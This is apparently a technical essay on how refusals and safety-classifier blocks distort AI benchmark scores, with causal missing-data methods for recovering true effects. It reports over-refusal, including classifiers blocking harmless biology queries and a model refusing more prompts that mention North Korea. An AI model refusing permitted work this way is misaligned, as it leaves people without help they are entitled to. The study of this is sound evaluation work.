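LatchBio doesn't explain the difference, but scaffolds do change the text that a classifier could react to. LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* compared 508 pairs of runs and found that Opus 5 wrote about three times as much reasoning in Claude Code as in Pi (25,400 characters per run against 8,800). The answers from the two scaffolds were both right or both wrong in 87% of trials, and each scaffold did better in about half of the rest. If Fable 5.1 behaves similarly, the scaffold has little effect on accuracy but a large effect on refusals, so the way the evaluator scores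 refusals could account for most of any measured difference between the two scaffolds.

A scaffold's instructions can also trigger a block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer documentation page, describes a category of refusal for prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. The request may be a scratchpad section in the system prompt or a "reasoning" field in a tool's input. A scaffold that contains such a request could cause refusals on items about any topic.

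Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 passed 100% of its unrefused attempts at transmissibility tasks in Pi and 58% in Claude Code, because in Pi it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in Claude Code. Refusals in Pi therefore fell on the harder tasks within a single topic, as they did in Case B. This evidence is tentative because the topic has only 13 tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can correct for the effect of refusals on measured capability, since its size and direction vary between configurations. That is a good argument against applying one correction factor to every system, but it doesn't rule out adjusting each system's score with its own task-level records.

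### The progress of the run

Topic and scaffold are fixed before a run begins, but some refusals depend on what happens during it. On LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks, most blocks came almost immediately, which suggests that a classifier reacted to the prompt. On the other benchmarks, most came after Fable 5.1 had started its analysis. In the median such run, the model had produced about 1,900 output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and four shell commands before the block. In 40% of these runs, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for single-cell data. LatchBio infers that the model was looking at the raw data when the block came.

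Whether a run is blocked partway through can depend on how well it is going. In a task with an unlabeled protein sequence, for example, an agent that correctly identifies the protein as a toxin might write the word "toxin" and trigger the classifier, while an agent that misidentifies it carries on and gives a wrong answer. Accuracy on the answered items would then be too low, because the refused runs were the better ones. The opposite could also happen, because a struggling agent tends to write more text, which creates more chances to trigger a classifier. In a causal diagram, the treatment has an arrow to the agent's progress, which has arrows to both R and Y.

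The transcript records progress only up to the block. Although Anthropic's documentation sensibly tells developers building a product to discard partial output after a refusal, an evaluator should keep it, because two runs that had done the same work by the 1,500th token are a better match than two that only share a topic.

One block can also affect the rest of a task. After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's system may send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback for about an hour. In a 30-step agent task, a block at step 3 could therefore mean that the fallback handles the remaining 27 steps, even if Fable 5.1 would have been allowed to do most of them.

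### The wording of the prompt

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) varied a single attribute in otherwise matching prompts. They wrote 60 prompts that combined two nationalities (American and North Korean), six descriptions of a person's mental health and five social situations, such as renting out a room. Three small open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, responded to each prompt in two versions, giving 360 responses. Another 360 responses came from prompts that asked what action to take in areas such as housing assistance.

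Gemma and Mistral refused nothing. In the first set, Llama refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60. Because the prompts paired each nationality with the same combinations of other details, mentioning North Korea very likely raised the refusal rate, but the reason is less certain. Kashif and colleagues point out that the refusals may reflect international sanctions rather than a bias against North Koreans. Either explanation supports the arrow from wording to R, though the evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters.

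Audits of bias in language models often drop refusals before scoring the responses. Kashif and colleagues tested whether including the refusals would reveal the unequal treatment. They used seven scoring instruments: two dictionaries of biased or hurtful words, a classifier of toxic comments, and four language models as judges. The table leaves out the toxicity classifier and the two Gemma judges, which flagged either most responses or none. For the other four instruments, the table shows the North Korean score divided by the American score, so a higher number means more measured bias in responses about North Koreans.

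| Instrument | First set, answers only | With refusals | Second set, answers only | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | undefined | undefined |

For three of the instruments, adding the refusals made the responses about North Koreans look less biased, because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive. HurtLex moved the other way because its software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in its list of hurtful words. Without that entry, its ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97. None of the instruments could have detected the disparity, since each scores one response at a time and the disparity appears only when responses are compared. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next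 to the bias score of its answers. The same advice suits a capability benchmark, where a separate column for R preserves information that is lost when refusals are scored as zero.

Smaller changes in wording matter too, though perhaps less for whether a model refuses than for whether a scoring program can read its reply. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues asked models which of two passages better answered a query about COVID-19. They showed each model 250 items in both passage orders and under two wordings of the instruction, for a total of 1,000 calls per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the scoring program couldn't read. Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of its calls, and Haiku 4.5 refused none.

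Bellibatlu and colleagues don't report how often rewording changed whether a judge refused, but their counts allow an estimate. They treat 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs as undetermined. If these are the pairs with at least one refusal, then 119 pairs had two refusals and 11 had one, which accounts for all 249 refusals (2 × 119 + 11). Rewording would then have changed whether Sonnet refused in only about 2% of pairs, so the content of the item mattered far more. Among the calls Sonnet did attempt, 32.7% of replies were unreadable under one wording and 12.2% under the other. An evaluator who coded refusals and unreadable replies the same way would conclude that wording had a large effect on refusals.

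### The version of the safeguards

The same prompt may get an answer one month and a refusal the next. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers behind many of Fable 5's refusals. When a classifier detects a harmful output or a request for a restricted biology task, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic trains the biology classifier on data based on a written set of rules, called a constitution. At launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology queries, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic accepted these false alarms because it thought misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

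In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. If the old classifier blocked 40% of a set of health questions, an 85% cut would leave 6% blocked and raise the answer probability from 60% to 94%.

The change varied greatly by type of request. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next model, says the 85% applies to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Queries about life sciences research and development still go to the Opus models. This fits LatchBio's results from more than three weeks after the update, and Vals AI also found that Fable 5.1 still refused often on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity. A benchmark of simple medical questions could therefore have a very different refusal rate after August,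 while TxBench-PP's might hardly change.

Answer probabilities therefore need to be reported with a date. If an evaluator ran the untrained system in July and the trained one in September, the two sets of refusals would differ partly because of the new classifier. The change went in the other direction between Mercor's two tests of Fable 5 on software tasks, because the later version had an additional cybersecurity classifier.

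Running both arms on the same day doesn't completely solve the problem, because developers may give a more capable model stricter safeguards. According to its documentation, Anthropic sets each model's safeguards based on its capability. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the company says it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model's abilities had increased, and that the model's cybersecurity classifiers are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. A training method that improves a model's skills can therefore lead the developer to add safeguards that cause more refusals, even if the model itself is no more inclined to refuse. For the evaluator this is still A → R, and it is particularly awkward because the topics with the largest gains may also have the most new refusals.

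### Recorded and hidden causes

An evaluator can record the topic, wording, arm, scaffold, model version and date for every item, answered or not, so an adjustment can use these causes. Anthropic's system returns a refusal category, such as "bio" or "cyber", only for refused items, so the category can't be used to match them with answered ones. To adjust for category, the evaluator would have to label all the items by a separate method, such as having a person or another model classify the prompts.

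Other causes are hidden. A classifier may compute a risk score that outsiders never see, and a model may be more or less confident in an answer it doesn't give. The risk score does no harm if, among items with the same recorded features, it is unrelated to whether the answer would be right, because refusals based on it are then random with respect to correctness. Confidence is a bigger problem because it is related to both refusal and correctness.

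Knowing whether a classifier or the model refused helps the evaluator judge how likely such a hidden cause is. A classifier that blocks a prompt before the model starts can't respond to the model's confidence, and the evaluator has the same text that the classifier used. A classifier that blocks after 1,900 tokens may respond to something related to the quality of the work, and a model that declines by itself may do so because its confidence is low. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that provider blocks were much more common than model refusals in most configurations. For example, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4%.

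Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that classifier blocks and model refusals both appear with the stop reason "refusal". The category field shows which classifier fired, so an evaluator who saves only the stop reason can't tell the two apart.

### Errors in detecting refusals

R is a measurement and can be wrong. Kashif and colleagues searched for refusals using phrases such as "I can't", but their original search pattern had a straight apostrophe, so it missed the 20 Llama refusals in the second set that had a curly one. All 20 were responses to North Korean prompts. As a result, the search found 71 refusals instead of 91, and the ratio of North Korean to American refusals came out as 1.15 instead of 1.76.

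Searches also produce false alarms. In the first set, 4 of the 67 responses the filter flagged were real answers that happened to contain a refusal phrase, and all 4 were also about North Koreans. Removing them lowered the ratio from 2.25 to 2.15. Both kinds of error were concentrated in one group, so they biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

A missed refusal can greatly lower a system's score on a capability benchmark because the scoring program usually counts it as a wrong answer. Suppose that in Case A the filter misses 20 of the trained system's 300 refusals and the other 280 are dropped. The system's accuracy on biology is then 60 / 120 = 50% instead of 60%. The untrained system also scores 50%, so the 10-point gain disappears.

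Reason codes identify refusals more reliably than phrases do, but they differ between companies and tools. Anthropic's interface returns a refusal as a successful response, often with no text, so a program that checks only for errors will record a blank answer. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a final refusal from the same model as "content_filter". Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a program that recognizes only one company's code would find no refusals from the others. In their own data, treating Sonnet's refusals as unreadable replies would have given a formatting failure rate of 41.7%, while the true rate among attempted calls was 22.4%.

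Fallbacks can cause the opposite error, giving R = 1 to an item that the tested model never answered. Anthropic's system normally inserts a marker where one model takes over from another. It inserts none when it sends a later request directly to the fallback, because no model declined that request. An evaluator who searches only for markers would then credit Fable 5 with an answer from Opus. In its documentation, Anthropic directs developers to the usage record, which lists every model that ran.

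Some runs don't fit either value of R. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, 509 of 5,136 runs left no usable output, and the published refusal rates count these runs as not blocked. If some of them were undetected blocks, the true rates are higher. Kashif and colleagues checked every refusal in their first set by hand, but they didn't randomly sample the responses that the filter had passed, so they couldn't estimate how many refusals it missed. On a benchmark, such a sample should come from each arm separately, since a new training method can change the phrases a model uses to refuse.

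## When can the effect be recovered from the answered items?

An evaluator who knows what causes refusals can diagram those causes to decide whether the answered items are enough to compute the full-answer effect. Mohan, Pearl and Jin Tian introduced these diagrams, called missingness graphs or m-graphs, in 2013. In Case A, the method recovers the true gain of 7 points from the same results file that gave +12.7 and −9. In Case B, it shows that no calculation on the results file alone can recover the gain.

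### How to draw a missing score

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. Drawing A → Y means only that the training method may affect correctness, whereas leaving out Y → R rules out any direct effect of correctness on refusal.

An m-graph adds two nodes for every variable that is sometimes missing. For a benchmark score Y, these are R and a proxy that equals Y when R = 1 and is blank when R = 0. The evaluator sees R and the proxy, but never sees Y for a refused item. The proxy's causes are always Y and R, so most diagrams leave it out. An m-graph can also include hidden variables, and a double-headed arrow such as Y ↔ R stands for a hidden common cause.

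Let W be the recorded item features that the evaluator takes into account, which in Case A is only the topic. The graph for Case A is then:

A → Y ← W

A → R ← W

Unless they state otherwise, Mohan and Pearl assume that R has no arrow to any variable except the proxy. A refusal then hides an answer without changing what the answer would have been. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines a missing value as the value the variable would have had if someone had set R to 1. This assumption suits refused items, because Y already means whether the model would be right if it answered. Agent tasks in which a block at one step changes the work that follows need a different kind of graph.

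### How to read independence from the arrows

Two variables can be related in the data even if neither causes the other. A procedure called d-separation shows which relationships a graph allows. The analyst lists every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether something blocks each one. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases with the same value of it. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021), in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, describe how this affects the three kinds of junction on a path:

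- In a chain, such as A → M → Y, conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path. If training improves an agent's progress M, and progress leads to success, comparing runs with equal progress removes that part of the relationship.
- In a fork, such as R ← W → Y, conditioning on the middle variable also blocks the path. Refusals and errors may both be common in biology but unrelated among biology items.
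- In a collider, such as A → R ← W, the rule is reversed. The path starts out blocked, and conditioning on the middle variable opens it.

If every path between two variables has at least one blocked junction, the variables are independent.

The collider explains the misleading gain in Case A. Arm and topic are unrelated across the whole benchmark, but dropping refusals conditions on R = 1, which opens the path A → R ← W → Y. The trained system is left with an easier mix of questions, which looks like an effect of training. In *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data*, Ceriscioli, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn researchers who learn causal graphs from data that discarding incomplete rows can create relationships between unrelated variables.

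Adjusting for every recorded feature is also risky because some may be colliders. Suppose an annotator labels an item "advanced" if it is hard or has alarming vocabulary. Of 400 items, half are hard and half have alarming vocabulary, and the two traits are unrelated, so there are 100 items of each combination. The system answers all items with ordinary vocabulary and 20% of those with alarming vocabulary. If it answered every item, it would get 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right, or 60% overall.

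Its accuracy on the answered items is also 60% (144 of 240), because vocabulary is unrelated to difficulty. Accuracy is 90% on the 100 unlabelled items and 38.6% on the labelled items that the system answered (54 of 140), so an evaluator who adjusts for the label gets 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 38.6 = 51.4%, which is almost 9 points too low. The adjustment creates this bias because the label is a collider between difficulty and vocabulary. Labelled items with ordinary vocabulary are all hard, and the system answers more of them than of the other labelled items.

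### What "recoverable" means

Mohan and Pearl call a quantity recoverable if some procedure estimates it consistently from the incomplete data, for every strictly positive distribution of observed data that the graph's assumptions can generate. A consistent estimate gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the number of cases grows. Recoverability depends on both the quantity and the graph, so the same set of results may be enough to answer one question but not another.

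*Recoverability of Joint Distribution from Missing Data* (Tian, 2016) gives an equivalent definition of recoverability in terms of pairs of models, which helps in proving that a quantity is not recoverable. If two models both fit the graph and predict exactly the same observed data, but give different values for the quantity, no procedure can recover it. More data wouldn't help, because both models would still fit equally well.

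"Strictly positive" means that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. If no cases of a given kind are recorded, the missing ones could have any values. Read literally, Mohan and Pearl's condition also requires some missing cases of every kind, but they note that recovery is sometimes possible without strict positivity. Ceriscioli and colleagues require only that complete cases have a positive probability. This weaker condition is the useful one for benchmarks. In Case A, for example, both systems answer every general item, and the absence of refusals there doesn't prevent recovery.

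### How to recover a quantity

The simplest method uses only the complete cases. If Y is independent of R given certain recorded features, accuracy among answered items with those features equals accuracy among all items with them. Mohan and Pearl point out that this can work even when the data are missing not at random (MNAR). Their example is a regression in which the outcome, the exposure and both background variables have missing values. Dropping incomplete records still gives the right regression because the outcome is independent of every cause of missingness, given the other variables in the regression.

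When a useful feature is itself incomplete, an analyst can sometimes split the target into factors and estimate each from a different set of cases. Suppose that refusals within biology depend on whether an item involves a pathogen, and that an annotator has labelled a random 200 of the 400 biology items. The data are MNAR, because refusal depends on a feature that is missing for half of the items. The labelled items look like this:

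| Labelled items | Number | Answered | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | 120 | 10 | 5 |
| No pathogen | 80 | 40 | 30 |

The share of pathogen items, 60%, comes from all 200 labelled items. The accuracies, 50% on pathogen items and 75% on the others, come from the 50 labelled items that the system answered. Weighting the accuracies by the shares gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 75 = 60%, compared with 70% when accuracy is calculated directly on those 50 items. Mohan and Pearl call this method sequential factorisation. It works if, in every factor, the variable being predicted is independent of the relevant R variables given the other variables in that factor.

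Sometimes no such split exists. Suppose a survey asks people whether they smoke and whether they drink. Smokers skip the drinking question half the time, drinkers skip the smoking question half the time, and nobody else skips a question. An analyst would need to know who drinks to recover the share of smokers, and who smokes to recover the share of drinkers. Mohan and Pearl avoid this circularity by working with both answers together. For each combination of smoking and drinking, they divide the share of people who reported that combination by the probability that people with that combination answer both questions.

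| Group | True number | Answered both questions | Chance of answering both | Recovered number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and drink | 400 | 100 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 400 |
| Smoke only | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Drink only | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Neither | 300 | 300 | 1 | 300 |

The probabilities come from the survey. Of the 400 people who reported drinking, 200 answered the question about smoking, so the probability that a drinker answers it is one half. Dropping incomplete forms would give an estimate of 18% for the share of people who both smoke and drink, when the true share is 40%. Guo and Nabi (2026) base their whole approach in *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* on this division. Weighting answered items by their answer probability uses the same idea.

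### What makes recovery impossible

We can correct for the survey's missing answers because smoking affects whether people answer about drinking, not whether they answer about smoking. Mohan and Pearl prove that the distribution of a variable, given some set of other variables, cannot be recovered if the variable and its own R are neighbours, meaning that an arrow joins them or they share a hidden cause. It also cannot be recovered if a path connects them on which every intermediate variable is a collider that the analyst has conditioned on.

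The "advanced" label is an example of the collider condition. Overall accuracy was recoverable in that example, but accuracy among labelled items was not. The true figure was 50% and the answered items gave 38.6%.

When no R variable affects another, Mohan and Pearl also give a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the joint distribution of all the variables. The condition is that no incomplete variable is a neighbour of its own R variable, or is connected to it by a path on which every intermediate variable is a collider that is at least partly recorded.

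These results assume nothing about the numbers beyond the graph. Mohan and Pearl show that some data still allow recovery. In their example, income affects whether people report their income, but everyone's work experience is recorded. If experience is related to income, and affects reporting only through income, an analyst can use experience to recover the distribution of income. Statisticians call a variable like experience a shadow variable.

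### From accuracy to an effect

An effect is what would happen if someone changed the treatment, and ordinary conditional probabilities don't always describe that. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim use the example of a barometer. A low reading predicts rain, but forcing the needle down doesn't make it rain. In Pearl's notation, do(A = a) means that someone sets A to a, rather than just observing that value. E[Y | do(A = 1)] is the accuracy the trained system would have if it answered every item, and the full-answer effect is E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)].

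An effect can be recovered only if it is identifiable, meaning that it could be computed from the data if nothing were missing. An evaluator who runs every item in both arms meets this condition, because the evaluator alone decides which system gets which item, so no arrow points into A in the graph. If every item were answered, the observed accuracy in each arm would be the accuracy under do(A = a), so missing answers are the main obstacle. Identifiability isn't enough, though, because the effect in Case B is identifiable and still can't be recovered.

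Comparisons between developers are harder. Suppose one company's model uses the training method and another's doesn't. The companies also differ in their data, computing budgets and safeguards, so the graph contains A ← developer → Y and perhaps developer → R. If every item were answered, the evaluator could tell which model is more accurate, but still couldn't attribute the difference to the training method. Running more items wouldn't help, because the comparison would still include only two companies.

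Zhang, Dashti and colleagues (2023), in *Recoverability and Estimation of Causal Effects Under Typical Multivariable Missingness Mechanisms*, examined ten graphs typical of epidemiology, where the treatment, the outcome and the background variables may all have missing values. With no hidden common causes of missingness, the average effect was recoverable in the graphs where no variable caused its own missingness. They proved that it was not recoverable when the treatment and a background variable each caused its own missingness, and conjectured the same when only the outcome did.

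Further simulations added hidden common causes of missingness to the graphs. In one of the graphs where no variable caused its own missingness, dropping incomplete records gave estimates off by more than 62% of the true effect when half the subjects had the treatment. Methods that filled in the missing values were off by less than 15% in five of the six scenarios. Dropping incomplete records can therefore give a bad estimate even when the effect is recoverable in principle.

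### Five graphs for refused items

Mohan and Pearl take their examples from surveys and medicine. The five graphs below illustrate how their rules apply to benchmark items. In all five, the evaluator runs every item in both arms, and only Y has missing values.

| Cause of the gaps | Graph | Is the full-answer effect recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Random crashes | A → Y ← W, nothing points to R | Yes |
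| Topic and arm | A → Y ← W, A → R ← W | Yes |
| Recorded progress M | A → M → Y, A → Y, M → R, A → R | Yes |
| Hidden difficulty H | A → Y ← H → R, A → R | No |
| Errors themselves | A → Y → R, A → R | No |

**Random crashes.** No path connects R to anything else, so the answered items are a fair sample:

E[Y | do(A = a)] = E[Y | A = a, R = 1]

The formula also holds if the server crashes more often in one arm, as long as the crashes are unrelated to the items. The only path between Y and R is then Y ← A → R, and comparing items within an arm blocks it. Losing 3% of the calls in one arm and 30% in the other would reduce precision but wouldn't bias the comparison.

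**Topic and arm.** This is the graph for Case A. Two paths connect Y and R, Y ← A → R and Y ← W → R, and both are forks. The derivation starts by splitting accuracy by topic:

E[Y | do(A = a)] = sum over w of P(w | do(A = a)) × E[Y | do(A = a), W = w]

Each remaining step uses one fact about the graph:

1. Changing the system doesn't change an item's topic, so P(w | do(A = a)) is simply P(w), the topic's share of the whole benchmark.
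2. Nothing points into A, so E[Y | do(A = a), W = w] equals E[Y | A = a, W = w].
3. Conditioning on A and W blocks both paths between Y and R, so restricting the average to answered items doesn't change it.

The result is:

E[Y | do(A = a)] = sum over w of P(w) × E[Y | A = a, W = w, R = 1]

With Case A's topic shares (60% general, 40% biology) and its accuracies on the answered items, the formula gives:

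- A = 0: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%
- A = 1: 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60 = 75%

These are the true accuracies, and their difference is the true effect of 7 points. The refused items have no scores, but the evaluator knows their topics and so can count them in P(w).

It is easy to take the topic shares from the wrong set of items. *Adjustment Criteria for Recovering Causal Effects from Missing Data* (Saadati and Tian, 2019) studies a formula that also takes these shares from complete cases, replacing P(w) with P(w | R = 1). In Case A, biology makes up 27.7% of all answered items (460 of 1,660), so this formula would give 71.7% and 78.1%, a gain of 6.4 points.

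Saadati and Tian prove a necessary and sufficient condition for the complete-case formula to be valid. Case A fails this condition because topic affects both refusal and correctness. The condition applies only to that formula, so an effect that fails it may still be recoverable by another method, as the effect in Case A is.

**Recorded progress.** Here a classifier reacts to how far an agent has got, and training affects progress. Let M = 1 if the agent has reached a certain checkpoint before any block can occur. Conditioning on A and M blocks every path between Y and R, which gives:

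E[Y | do(A = a)] = sum over m of P(m | A = a) × E[Y | A = a, M = m, R = 1]

The weights are now P(m | A = a), each arm's own distribution of progress, because the treatment affects progress. Suppose each system runs 1,000 tasks, and training raises the number of runs that reach the checkpoint from 500 to 700. In both arms, runs that reach the checkpoint would succeed 80% of the time, and the others 30%. A classifier lets through 20% of the runs that reach the checkpoint and all of the others.

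| Method | A = 0 | A = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with each arm's own weights | 55% | 65% | +10 |
| Blocked runs dropped | 38.3% | 45.9% | +7.6 |
| Same weights in both arms | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The formula gives the true effect. Using the same weights in both arms, as an evaluator would when adjusting for topic, gives an estimate of zero, because training helps only by getting more runs to the checkpoint.

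Mohan and Pearl analyze a medical version of this problem, in which patients leave a trial because of side effects. Unmeasured poor health makes both side effects and bad outcomes more likely. The effect can still be recovered because side effects are recorded for every patient. Similarly, an evaluator needs a record of progress for every run. If the classifier blocks some runs before the checkpoint, M is also missing for those runs, and the formula no longer applies as it stands.

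**Hidden difficulty.** Within a topic, harder items cause both errors and refusals. Nobody has recorded the difficulty, so the path Y ← H → R stays open. Y and R are neighbours in Mohan and Pearl's sense, and the effect can't be recovered. If the evaluator had a good measure of difficulty for every item, such as the share of human experts who solve it, difficulty would become part of W and the topic formula would work.

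**Errors themselves.** In Case B, the trained system is more likely to refuse items it would get wrong. Its accuracy on the answered biology items is 80%, so the topic formula gives 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 80 = 83%, an apparent effect of +15 points instead of +7. Dropping the refusals without adjusting for topic gives +15.5, so the adjustment corrects almost none of the error.

Two models are enough to prove that no other formula would do better. The trained system's biology results are 80 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 300 blanks. Both of these models produce exactly those results:

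| | Would get right | Answers, if right | Would get wrong | Answers, if wrong | Full-answer effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 240 | 1 in 3 | 160 | 1 in 8 | +7 |
| Model 2 | 200 | 2 in 5 | 200 | 1 in 10 | +3 |

Both models fit the graph, and nothing in the results file can be used to choose between them. For a benchmark where only Y has missing values, this settles the case that Zhang, Dashti and colleagues left as a conjecture for their larger graphs. The same numbers can also be used to prove the result for hidden difficulty, if the hard items are exactly the ones the system would get wrong.

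### A topic that is always refused

Suppose the trained system in Case A refuses all 400 biology items. The graph is unchanged, but the formula now needs the system's accuracy on answered biology items, and there are none. If the system would have got 60% of the biology items right, its full accuracy is 75% and the effect is +7. If it would have got 30% right, its full accuracy is 63% and the effect is −5. The results file is the same either way. This is a failure of positivity, and adding more biology items wouldn't help if the system refused those too.

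The evaluator can still correctly report an effect of 5 points on the 600 general items, but this is not an estimate of the effect on the full benchmark.

Broad categories can hide the problem. In LatchBio's tests of Fable 5.1, for example, a single "biology" category would contain plenty of answers, so the formula would produce a number, but it would use zebrafish answers in place of the nearly absent virus answers. Splitting the category would expose the gap. More detailed features make the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption more plausible, but they often leave fewer answered items in each group.

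Very low answer probabilities make estimates unstable, even when they aren't zero. Guo and Nabi assume that the probability stays above some fixed positive number, partly because the variance of their estimates might not be finite otherwise. If a system answers 1 item in 100, each answer represents 100 items, so a single lucky guess can change the result noticeably.

### Larger graphs

When only Y has gaps, there is a single R, and an evaluator can usually check the paths by hand. An agent task scored at each step has an R for each step, and one R may affect the next. For example, if a block at step 3 sends the later steps to a fallback, the tested model has no scores for those steps either. Mohan and Pearl's necessary and sufficient condition doesn't cover arrows between R variables.

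Bhattacharya, Nabi and colleagues (2019) developed a more general algorithm in *Identification In Missing Data Models Represented By Directed Acyclic Graphs*. It treats each R as a variable an experimenter could set to "recorded", and works out the answer probability for one R after another. The order matters because setting one R can restrict the remaining data to a biased selection of cases. Sometimes the algorithm must handle several variables at once, or treat a partly recorded variable as hidden. It recovers distributions that earlier methods could not, but Bhattacharya and colleagues gave no efficient way to search for a valid order in general, and left open whether the algorithm finds every recoverable distribution.

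Guo and Nabi criticise the earlier work for offering no constructive way to check a given graph. Their algorithm builds a tree that tracks where each step introduces selection bias and whether another step can avoid it. If the whole distribution cannot be recovered, the tree can still show which narrower quantities are recoverable.

*Full Law Identification In Graphical Models Of Missing Data* (2020) provides an algorithm for recovering a more demanding target, the full law, which is the joint distribution of the variables and their missingness. The algorithm is complete, so if it fails, the full law can't be recovered. *Recursive Equations For Imputation Of Missing Not At Random Data* (2025) adds that the matching graphical test assumes strict positivity. An evaluator usually doesn't need the full law and can sometimes recover the scores without it.

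Take a task with two steps, in which step 1 loses its score at random. Whether step 2 gets an answer depends on two things: whether step 1 was right and whether it has a score. Bhattacharya and colleagues call this pattern a colluder and prove that it always makes the full law unrecoverable. The reason is that nobody can learn how step 1's correctness affects step 2 among runs where the score for step 1 is missing. But the joint distribution of the two scores can be recovered without knowing this, because the formula uses step 2's answer probability only for runs where step 1 has a score:

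P(y1, y2) = P(y1, y2, R1 = 1, R2 = 1) / [P(R1 = 1) × P(R2 = 1 | y1, R1 = 1)]

The evaluator can estimate every term on the right from the results file.

### What the data can test

All of these results depend on the graph, so an evaluator needs to know which parts of it the data could contradict. Claims that involve only recorded variables are easy to test. The random-crash graph implies that R is unrelated to topic, which is false in Case A, where the trained system answers 100% of general items and 25% of biology items. In the progress graph, an evaluator can test whether training affects refusal only through progress by comparing refusal rates in the two arms among runs with the same progress.

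The most important claim is much harder to test. Mohan and Pearl prove that data with only one incomplete variable can never contradict the MAR assumption, so the topic graph and the error graph can fit the same results equally well. Mohan and Pearl also warn that if an evaluator fills in the missing scores by assuming that refusal is unrelated to correctness, a test on the completed data will find no relationship between the two, even if one exists.

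The MAR assumption becomes testable when two or more variables are incomplete. If the evaluator runs a benchmark in both arms, each item has two such variables, Y(0) and Y(1). If refusals in both arms depend only on topic, whether the trained system refuses an item should be unrelated to whether the untrained system got it right, among items on the same topic that the untrained system answered.

Suppose, as before, that the untrained system in Case A answered every item that the trained system answered. The untrained system answered 360 biology items. It got 50 right of the 100 that the trained system also answered, and 130 right of the 260 that the trained system refused. Both rates are 50%, so the test gives no sign of a problem. In Case B, the numbers might be 65 of 100 and 115 of 260, or 65% and 44%. That gap would show that the trained system tends to refuse items that the untrained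 system found hard, and that topic alone doesn't explain the refusals.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. Mohan and Pearl note that, in general, data can refute the MAR assumption but never verify it, and a failure suggests where an arrow is missing from the graph. In Case B, the evaluator could respond by adding the untrained system's result to W for the items it answered. After a pass, the trained system's refusals may still depend on something the untrained system's answers don't reveal. For example, if training taught the system some new biology and it abstains on the questions this knowledge doesn't cover, its refusals could be unrelated to the untrained system's results and still depend on whether its own answers would be right.

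## How does a doubly robust estimate work?

The topic formula recovered the 7-point gain in Case A because the benchmark had only two topics, each with plenty of scored items in both arms. Real benchmarks have more features. If an evaluator records 20 topics, five task lengths, whether the prompt has alarming vocabulary and whether the task comes with a data file, there are 400 combinations, and many will have no scored items. The evaluator then needs a statistical model to make estimates for one combination using data from similar ones.

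An outcome model, m(X), predicts the chance that the system's answer to an item with recorded features X would be correct. An answer-probability model, p(X), predicts the chance that the system answers such an item. An evaluator can estimate accuracy with either model alone. A doubly robust estimator combines them and is consistent if at least one model is right. All of these methods rely on the same condition as the topic formula. Within an arm, refusal must be unrelated to correctness among items with the same recorded features, and items of every kind must have some chance of an answer.

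### Predicting the missing scores

Imputation fills in missing values. The evaluator fits an outcome model to the scored items in one arm, uses it to predict a value for every item in the benchmark, and averages the predictions. The evaluator then does the same for the other arm and subtracts one average from the other to get the effect. Kang and Schafer (2007) explain in *Demystifying Double Robustness* that this works because, if missingness is unrelated to the outcome given the features, a relationship learned from the recorded cases also holds for the missing ones. In the topic formula, a simple example, the prediction for each item is the system's accuracy on scored items with the same topic.

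Imputation fails if the outcome model is wrong about the refused items. Suppose the evaluator leaves topic out of the model. The model then predicts 81.4% for every item, which is the trained system's accuracy on everything it answered, and the estimate is the same as if the evaluator had dropped the refusals. Kang and Schafer point out that this happens with any regression whose features don't help to predict the outcome.

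A model that fits the scored items well can still be wrong about the unscored ones. Kang and Schafer's *Rejoinder* (2007) discusses a simulation by the statistician Tan in which a regression explained about 99% of the variation in the recorded outcomes. Its predictions for the missing outcomes were biased because the true relationship changed direction among cases that were rarely recorded. An outcome model fitted to zebrafish tasks and used to predict scores on virus tasks would run the same risk.

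### Weighting the scored items

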